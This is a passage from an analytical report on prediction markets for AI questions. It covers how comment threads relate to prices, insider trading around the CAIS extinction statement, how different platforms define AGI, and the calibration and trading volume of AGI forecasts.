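The measure runs from −1, when all the money goes to B, to 1, when it all goes to A. The models had to predict its sign over the next 18 hours. Past buying predicted the sign well, because people who are buying one side now tend to keep buying it. Adding the volume of comments, their emotional tone and the side they supported raised the models' score only from 0.780 to 0.788.

Toxicity, a measure of insults, threats and obscenity, was the most informative kind of comment data taken alone, with a score of 0.586. It did better than guessing in 43 of the 53 markets that could be scored, but it added nothing useful to the best combined model. An outcome was also no more likely to win when commenters favoured it overall across the market's whole life.

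Sultan and Morstatter also examined whether opinion in the comments shifts before the price does. They used the language model Claude Sonnet 5 to label each comment as supporting, opposing or neutral towards an outcome, given the market's criteria. The net stance towards the leading outcome is the share of comments that support it minus the share that oppose it. Net stance averaged −0.080 in the day before another outcome took the lead, compared with +0.025 at other times.

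This could have happened because opinion is more divided when the price is near 50 cents, which is also when the leader is most likely to change. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only blocks with a price more than 20 cents away from 50. Twenty-seven markets had enough data, and in 23 of them comments were more hostile to the leader before a reversal than at other times. If hostility and reversals were unrelated, about half the markets would show this pattern, and a result at least as lopsided as 23 to 4 would occur about three times in 10,000.

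The stance of comments did not clearly help predict individual reversals. Adding stance to a model based on the market's price and trading raised its score on blocks with comments from 0.394 to 0.414, but scores varied by about 0.107 between groups of markets, so the gain could easily be noise. Of the 380 blocks that each model ranked most likely to precede a reversal, 178 did so for the model with stance and 172 for the model without it. The price's distance from 50 cents was nearly as useful for prediction as all the other information combined.

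These findings are compatible because the 23 of 27 figure compares averages. Only about one in ten blocks with comments came before a reversal, so most spells of hostility towards the leader were not followed by one. A six-hour block may also contain only one comment, so a single joke can determine its stance.

None of this shows that comments cause price moves. A news report can lead some people to comment within minutes and others to trade the next morning, and the comments would then predict the trades without influencing them. Dahlke and colleagues found that election comments peaked at 53,156 in the week of the 2024 American election and reached 48,480 in the week of Romania's presidential runoff, which is consistent with events driving discussion. People who have just bought shares may also comment to defend their bets while others are still buying for the same reasons they did.

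Comments may affect trading even though the improvements in the table are small. If a comment persuades readers to buy within the hour, their purchases enter the trading history for that block. Adding the comment to a model that already has this history then improves its predictions only slightly.

Some of the patterns may also be accidental. Before running the tests, Sultan and Morstatter examined more than two million correlations between comments and trading in the same markets, and used the results to choose settings such as the length of the blocks. They tested each model on markets left out of its training data, but did not repeat the study on a new set of markets.

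### Comments and mistaken prices

If discussion helps traders notice errors, prices should recover from mistakes faster in markets with busy threads. Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, which randomly pushed Manifold prices up or down, offers some evidence. After a week, the original ten-point gap between markets pushed up and those pushed down had shrunk to 6.9 points in markets with at least the median number of comments and to 8.4 points in the others. If comments had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 7% of the time.

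Rasooly and Rozzi used the number of comments, along with trading volume, as a measure of how active a market was. They randomized the pushes but not the number of comments. Questions with many commenters usually have many traders, and the number of traders made almost the same difference to the recovery. The extra traders could therefore explain the result even if none of them read the comments. The threads were short, with an average of 3.5 comments and a maximum of 83, so the comparison is mostly between markets with hardly any discussion and markets with a little.

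### The statement on AI extinction

The best-documented case of talk and trading around an AI question began on 20 May 2023, when a Manifold user called Quinesweeper opened three markets on whether another well-known letter or statement about AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July. Quinesweeper knew that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, was preparing such a statement. The one-sentence statement called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

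The May market opened at 50%, and traders without inside information soon pushed it down to 10%. According to Manifold's account, a well-known user called Firstuserhere then kept buying YES, about 300 mana ($3) at a time, while others kept pushing the price back down. Firstuserhere worked on AI and later wrote the question about OpenAI hinting at AGI. On 21 May Quinesweeper began to buy YES too. Commenters suspected that someone was trading on inside information, or that a new user planned to resolve the market dishonestly in his own favour. Manifold's staff promised to correct any false resolution, so that traders could bet on the statement alone.

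CAIS was still collecting signatures, and an early leak could have spoiled the announcement, so it asked Quinesweeper to delete the market. He sold his shares and asked Manifold to remove the page. Manifold replied that it had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets, but said he could hide comments, though this might attract attention. He hid some comments, took the market off the site's public lists and changed his username. Other users found this strange and shared the link more widely.

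By then a user called Hyperion had also seen the statement's text, signatories and release date, and had told two others on 23 May. All three bet heavily on YES and filled the thread with copies of the same joke text, and other users joined in as a game. Manifold could not tell whether the three wanted to protect CAIS or to keep buying cheap shares. Some traders came to believe that there was no statement and that people were buying YES only for fun.

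Firstuserhere had truthfully said in the thread that he had no inside information. He later learned the release date from people he knew, stopped commenting and kept buying, while others still relied on his earlier statement. Several people with inside knowledge agreed not to buy above 55% so that the price would not expose them.

The site's top trader, Jack, was 95% sure that somebody had inside information. But he concluded that the date was still uncertain, because Firstuserhere was willing to pay much more for YES in the June and July markets than in the May one. He put the chance for May at 55%, bet against it when the price was above that, and lost.

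On 30 May, Katja Grace, an AI researcher who had signed the statement, bought YES and raised the price from 59% to 92%. She had stayed up refreshing the CAIS website, and traded 24 minutes before CAIS announced the statement on Twitter.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, objected afterwards that the market had created an unnecessary risk. He accepted that people learned more from it about whether a letter was coming, but thought a rushed release would have left the public worse informed overall. Manifold apologised for the stress and agreed that an early leak could have weakened the statement. It still expected to keep refusing to delete markets for such reasons, partly because deleting one would itself attract attention.

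Readers of Manifold's account disagreed about whether the insiders had done anything wrong. One argued that anyone who traded on the statement after promising to keep it secret had broken that promise, but that someone who heard about it from a friend might be free to trade. Another saw no problem, arguing that insider trading makes the price more accurate in a market meant to produce information.

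The case only partly supports this last argument. The insiders did reveal something, since a few outsiders correctly inferred a week or more in advance that a statement was coming. But people who knew the date should have valued a YES share at nearly 1 mana, and the price was still 59% when the statement appeared. Insiders make the price accurate if they compete to buy, but here some of them agreed to hold the price down, and the thread helped them do so. Hyperion said afterwards that "many AI markets on Manifold are heavily insider traded". If outsiders come to believe this, they may stop betting, and insiders would then gain less from revealing what they know.

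### An experiment that would settle it

To find out whether comments move prices, researchers would have to decide at random which markets get them. They could write a short, accurate comment, such as a link to a new test result, for each of several hundred questions, post the comments for a random half, and then compare prices between the two halves. By varying the content, they could learn whether evidence, opinions and clarifications of the criteria have different effects.

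Rasooly and Rozzi calculated that 849 markets in three equal groups would give them a 90% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two of the groups after a week. A two-group experiment with similarly variable prices would need about 566 markets to do the same. Detecting a one-point difference would take nine times as many, about 5,100. Researchers could use fewer markets if they measured prices an hour after each comment, before other news had moved them much, but they would miss slower effects.

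A platform could run a better test by hiding comments from a random half of visitors. Everyone would still see the same price, so the platform would compare the two groups' trades. Visitors would need to be unaware that anything was missing. Manifold's existing option to hide a comment wouldn't work, because it leaves a visible marker and anyone can click to read the text.

Researchers have switched chat on and off in laboratory studies, but nobody appears to have published such an experiment on a live prediction market.

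## How AI prices compare with one another and with events

On 8 June 2026, Kalshi's price for OpenAI announcing before 2028 that it had reached AGI was 29%. A month earlier, Manifold's price for anyone building AGI by the same date was 15%. One would expect Manifold's price to be higher, because its question can resolve YES through any company, not only OpenAI.

Both prices can be right if OpenAI might announce AGI without having built anything that Manifold's moderators would accept as AGI. Even if OpenAI builds every system that the moderators would accept and announces it immediately, about 14 of Kalshi's 29 percentage points would still have to come from announcements that the moderators would reject.

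The table lists the main open questions. Kalshi's June prices come from Solflare's *Big Tech & Business*. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies a Metaculus question word for word. The Polymarket price is older than the others. The Information gave a single range for Polymarket and Kalshi around the end of 2025.

| Question | What counts | Deadline | Price or date | People | Volume |
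|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, AGI before 2028 | An AI that could in theory do any intellectual task a human can | End of 2027 | 15% (9 May 2026) | 305 | About 150,000 mana |
| Manifold, *AGI When?* | Passing a long, adversarial Turing test | Answers run to 2049 | Expected year 2046 (9 May 2026) | About 1,100 | – |
| Manifold, copy of Metaculus's general AI question | As on Metaculus | 2100 | Expected year 2036 (18 April 2026) | 23 | About 12,000 mana |
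| Kalshi, AGI at OpenAI | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | End of 2026, 2027 or 2029 | 15% (3 April 2026), 29% and 46% (8 June 2026) | – | $809,530 in total |
| Polymarket, AGI at OpenAI | OpenAI or its official representative announces AGI | End of 2026 | 11–15% (late 2025) | 504 | $78,000 (11 June 2026) |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes a set of tests | None before 2200 | Median 23 August 2028 (26 July 2026) | About 1,800 | No bets |
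| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes a harder set, including robotics | None soon | Median October 2032 (26 July 2026) | About 1,900 | No bets |

At another time after mid-May 2026, the median dates for Metaculus's two questions were earlier, at 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030. The market prices are all from before September, when OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra.

### What counts as AGI

The two real-money exchanges use nearly the same criterion, but Polymarket will consider "a consensus of credible reporting" as well as OpenAI's own statements. Kalshi's rule, as Solflare reports it, mentions only OpenAI. Neither rule covers an announcement that OpenAI later retracts.

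A Kalshi staff member decides such cases on that platform. Astral Codex Ten describes one from 2025, when Kalshi had promised to settle a market on the Oscars' television audience once a major news source published the figure. The *New York Times* published a number within minutes, without calling it preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Kalshi paid out on the first number. If it treated OpenAI's statements the same way, a careless claim could settle the market even if the company corrected it a day later.

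OpenAI also has its own reasons to announce AGI early or late. It might announce early as advertising. But under its agreement with Microsoft as it stood in early 2025, Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI, which the companies had reportedly defined as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits.

Metaculus uses tests instead of announcements. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for a single system that can, among other things,

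- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots
- score at the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from pictures of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

None of this sounds hard for recent models, but the detailed conditions are hard to meet. The system must have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training, and AI companies seldom reveal what their training data contain. A judge in the Turing test could also identify a commercial chatbot by asking for something that its terms of service forbid. The question could therefore stay open long after a system has the relevant abilities, because nobody has built and tested one under these conditions.

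The criteria for general AI include a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, a robotics task and two benchmarks. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, the system must average 90% and score at least 75% in every subject. On APPS, a set of programming problems, it must solve 90% at the first attempt. By early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o had reached 88.7% on MMLU, so robotics looked like the main obstacle. An AI that could do all office work but not control a robot would fail, while one that passed every test could still be unable to carry out a project lasting several weeks, which most remote jobs require.

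Other questions leave the definition to a vote. Manifold users answer a monthly poll on whether weak AGI exists, and the poll does not define AGI. In 2024, a third of them said weak AGI existed, and the trend pointed to a majority by February 2025. In that same month, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was October 2027. Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had* also relies on a poll, but its list of possible years had gaps. Its author said the gaps were accidental and Manifold charged a lot to add answers.

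Resolving Manifold's series of questions on AGI before 2026, 2027, 2028 and so on requires judgement. The series' author deleted their account in early 2025, and in the thread under *Will we get AGI before 2026?* someone asked traders whether the series should follow *AGI When?*, which uses a demanding Turing test. In November, the moderators added a note tying the series to a different question. Until then, people had traded for months without knowing who would judge the outcome or by what standard.

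Manifold's copy of Metaculus's general AI question has the same wording and a later forecast, but there is no good evidence that the two crowds disagree. Manifold's expected year was 2036 in April 2026, while Metaculus's median was 2033 in October 2025 and 2032 in July 2026. An expected year is an average, so a few very late dates can raise it. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that general AI would arrive after June 2045. If those late dates averaged 2060, Metaculus's overall average would have been about 2040, several years later than Manifold's. The Manifold question also had only 23 traders.

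### What waiting and small stakes can explain

The cost of waiting for a payout is too small to explain the gap between Kalshi's 29% and Manifold's 15%. If Kalshi paid no interest on bets, people who could earn 4% a year elsewhere would have had no reason to trade there if they put the probability between 24% and 31%. Kalshi does pay interest, so the real range is narrower. The equivalent range on Manifold was 9% to 16%. The ranges don't overlap, so whatever probability these traders believed, they would have had a reason to trade in at least one of the markets.

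Someone who gave both events a 20% chance could have bought NO on Kalshi and YES on Manifold and expected to gain on each. But she would have been paid in dollars on Kalshi and mana on Manifold, and the two bets would not have protected her if OpenAI falsely announced AGI or another company achieved it.

Wording can explain the whole gap without any mispricing. Small stakes may account for a few points of it, since a random push to a Manifold price can last for two months, but a push would have to be unusually large and long-lasting to explain all of it.

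### How the prices have moved since February 2025

In February 2025, Manifold's prices were 14% for AGI before 2026, 47% for AGI before 2028 and 57% for AGI before 2029. The price for OpenAI announcing AGI during 2025 was 27% on Polymarket and 24% on Kalshi. As in 2026, the announcement had a higher price than AGI itself.

Manifold's price for 2028 then fell from 47% to 15% in fifteen months. Some of this fall was bound to happen if AGI did not arrive. Once 2025 had passed, the 14 points for that year were gone, and the remaining 33 points had to be compared with the remaining 86:

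(47 − 14) / (100 − 14) = 38%

If those 33 points were spread evenly over 2026 and 2027, the price would have been about 34% by 9 May 2026. The other 19 points of the fall must have another cause. Traders may have become more sceptical about AI or expected the moderators to be stricter than the original author, or a large trader may have left the market. The price history doesn't show which of these happened. Because the judge changed, 47% and 15% may not be estimates of the same event.

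### A median that moved later while AI improved

Metaculus's question about weakly general AI has kept the same criteria throughout, so its forecasts are easier to compare. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the community's forecast was 2050 in early 2020 and October 2042 about two years later. By 2023 it was January 2026. The table shows later forecasts. Half of the probability lies between the two dates in the third column.

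| Date | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | 21 October 2027 | December 2025 to March 2032 | 1,523 |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 | 1,663 |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 | 1,674 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | – | About 1,700 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | – | About 1,800 |
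| Another day after mid-May 2026 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | About 1,800 |

The median date on Metaculus was sixteen months later in July 2026 than in August 2025, even though AI kept improving in between. Metaculus users came to expect a top score of about 96% by the end of 2026 on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the puzzle test on which OpenAI's o3 had done well.

The passage of time alone would have moved the median later than August 2028, so the later date doesn't show that forecasters had grown more pessimistic. In August 2025, they gave a 25% chance of arrival by 9 January 2026 and a 50% chance by 19 April 2027. If the probability was spread evenly between those dates, they gave about a 36% chance of arrival by 26 July 2026. Someone who had since learned only that the system had not appeared would put the new median halfway through the remaining 64%, at the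 68th percentile of the old forecast. That falls around the middle of 2029, or a few months earlier if the probability thins out towards 2030.

On this reading, progress in AI brought the date forward, but not by enough to make up for the time that had passed. Some people may instead have entered a date in 2025 and never updated it. Their old forecasts could have kept the median early even if nobody had reacted to new models.

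Strict criteria could explain why progress had so little effect. Better programming or research skills don't help a system qualify if the obstacle is *Montezuma's Revenge* or the limit on SAT exams in the training data. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* gave the video game and the need for a single system as reasons for buying NO. That question could resolve YES only if a system of the kind Metaculus describes existed and industry experts agreed that it did.

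The crowd also changed slightly, with about 126 people joining between August 2025 and July 2026. If Metaculus had averaged all forecasts with equal weight, the median would have moved by less than six months even if every newcomer had chosen a date far in the future. But the site gives some users more weight, so a change in who is active could move the median more than the number of newcomers suggests. Some of the participation also isn't serious. In October 2025, the factors that users had listed as affecting the date included an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna, with 22 votes, and confirmed contracts for computing power, with none.

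The undated reading of September 2027 makes a steady trend doubtful. If it was taken after the July reading, forecasters brought the date forward by nearly a year within about ten weeks, around the time of GPT-6 Astra. If it was taken before, they pushed the date back by the same amount in a similar period.

A median can swing like this without a large change of opinion. In the forecast with a median of September 2027, the 25 percentage points of probability after the median are spread over 26 months, so a shift of about 11 points moves the median by a year. The effect is stronger for general AI. Its median was about mid-2030 in one reading from February 2025 and July 2032 in another, from Metaculus on the 22nd. In a forecast as spread out as the one centred on November 2030, a shift of about 8 points moves the median by two years.

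Metaculus users have shortened their forecast of the time between weakly general AI and superintelligence, from 42 months in February 2025 to 33 months in October 2025 and 28 months in 2026. They may have become less sure of when AI will pass the tests for weakly general AI, while expecting faster progress afterwards.

### Questions that have resolved

The clearest failures among AI milestone prices are those for an OpenAI announcement in 2025. Ten months before the deadline, YES cost about 27 cents on Polymarket. The year ended without an announcement, and the last YES trades recorded by Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket, were at a tenth of a cent. Anyone who bought NO at 73 cents in February made 37% in under a year. The interest buyers would forgo while waiting can't explain why YES was so expensive. At 4% a year, it would have deterred people from buying NO only if they put the probability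 of an announcement above about 24%.

Forecasts improved as the deadline approached. With two months left, forecasters on a Metaculus question listed beside Anthony's gave a 1% chance that any major laboratory would claim AGI that year. Metaculus had also asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of releasing it, and that question resolved NO.

Prices for AGI itself were lower and look more accurate in hindsight. Manifold's 14% for AGI before 2026 was about half of Polymarket's price for an announcement. The market on AGI before 2028 was still trading in May 2026, so the moderators evidently did not think AGI had arrived in 2025. Manifold's question about weak AGI by the end of 2025 was at 29% in March 2025, with 268 traders. When the author wrote that question, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. That date passed with the Metaculus question still open, as did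 the median of January 2026 from three years earlier. A single missed median is weak evidence against a forecast, because even a perfect forecast leaves a 50% chance that the event happens after the median date.

People who expected rapid progress predicted the mathematics olympiad result better than Christiano, who in 2022 gave AI at most an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025. Manifold's price for that outcome was about 82% in early 2025, five months before the contest. In July, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores.

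These cases suggest that traders were too quick to expect companies to claim AGI and that forecasters underestimated progress on well-defined tests, but there are too few cases to establish either pattern. The announcement markets on Polymarket and Kalshi were bets on the same event, and Manifold's AGI market for the same year was closely related, so together they count as little more than one observation.

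If an event has a 27% chance each time, ten independent attempts will all fail about 4% of the time, so ten failures in a row would be fairly strong evidence that a price of 27% was too high. With one deadline a year, ten results would take a decade to collect, and they would not be independent, because whatever delays AGI in one year is likely to delay it in the next.

### Calibration by subject, horizon and trade size

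Manifold says its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. That figure covers thousands of resolved questions on every subject, and calibration differs a great deal between subjects.

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* measured these differences in 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. For each group of trades, it fitted the equation

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the price

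If a is 0 and b is 1, prices match how often the outcomes occur. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, and if b is below 1, they are too extreme.

On Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before a market closed and 1.32 more than a month before, which agrees with the older evidence from Intrade. But the slopes differed widely by subject. Political prices were too close to 50% at almost every horizon, while weather prices in the last two days were too extreme. When a share cost 75 cents, the event happened about 89% of the time in political markets and 69% of the time in weather markets.

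The next table applies the slopes for trades made more than a month ahead to Kalshi's prices for an AGI announcement. It sets a to zero, so it shows only the effect of the slope.

| If AI questions behaved like | Slope | 15% before 2027 becomes | 29% before 2028 becomes | 46% before 2030 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.73 | 5% | 17% | 43% |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.36 | 9% | 23% | 45% |
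| Finance | 1.20 | 11% | 25% | 45% |
| Entertainment | 0.96 | 16% | 30% | 46% |

The correction matters most for the lowest price, which could correspond to a probability anywhere from 5% to 16%, depending on which subject AI resembles. The choice of subject makes little difference for prices near 50%.

Trade size also made a difference, but only in politics. For political trades on Kalshi, the slope was 1.74 for trades of more than 100 shares and 1.19 for trades of a single share. A price of 15% would therefore correspond to a real chance of about 5% in the large trades and 11% in the smallest. The larger trades took place at less accurate prices, even though people who bet more might be expected to know more. The result was not reliable on Polymarket, so it may be specific to Kalshi or its political markets.

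None of the study's subjects is AI, and the correction for the most similar subject may not apply to AI. The statistical model accounted for 87% of the variation between groups of trades when it had data on all of them, but it did poorly when the researcher left out a subject and tried to predict it from the others. About half of the variation between groups was probably noise.

The longest horizon in the study is "more than a month", so it groups shares bought five weeks before an election with shares bought two years before. Even a separate category for AI would consist mostly of questions about next month's rankings and releases. Traders can learn from hundreds of these questions how far to trust a rumour or a leaderboard. They can't learn about the first AGI in the same way, because it will arrive only once, too late for the lesson to improve the price.

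### Where the money goes

On 11 June 2026, Polymarket's question about an AGI announcement before 2027 had attracted $78,000 from 504 traders. Its question about whether Anthropic would have the best AI model at the end of that month had attracted $1.82 million, 23 times as much. A question about which model would lead two days later had already reached $59,300.

The pattern predates 2026. According to Struct, a market on whether OpenAI would announce AGI by June 2025 took in $273,000 in total. Two markets on the score of Anthropic's next Claude Mythos model when it entered the Arena leaderboard, with nearly identical thresholds of 1,530 and 1,540 points, took in a combined $309,000. Bets on a new OpenAI model once reached nearly $10 million in a week, according to The Information.

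Kalshi's AGI market is larger than Polymarket's, at $809,530 across all its deadlines, but even Polymarket's is not small compared with other serious questions. Asterisk put the median for potentially useful markets in early 2026 at about $42,000.

Traders who want to make money have good reason to prefer questions that resolve soon. On 11 June, a YES share on Anthropic leading at the end of the month cost about 85 cents. A trader who put the probability at 90% would expect to make 6% in under three weeks and could then bet the money again. On Kalshi, a NO share on an AGI announcement before 2030 cost about 54 cents. A trader who put the chance of an announcement at 20% would expect to make 48% over three and a half years, or less than 12% a year.

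The short questions also settle with little argument because a leaderboard shows who is first. Asterisk objects, however, that Arena ranks models by votes rather than objective tests.

More money would probably improve forecasts more in long-running markets than in short ones. Asterisk compared trading volume with accuracy in thousands of resolved markets on Kalshi and Polymarket. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate, but there was no statistically significant relationship among shorter ones. The comparison does not prove that money caused the accuracy, since popular long-running questions may also be easier to forecast. If it did, AI traders are putting most of their money into shorter markets, where it improves forecasts least.
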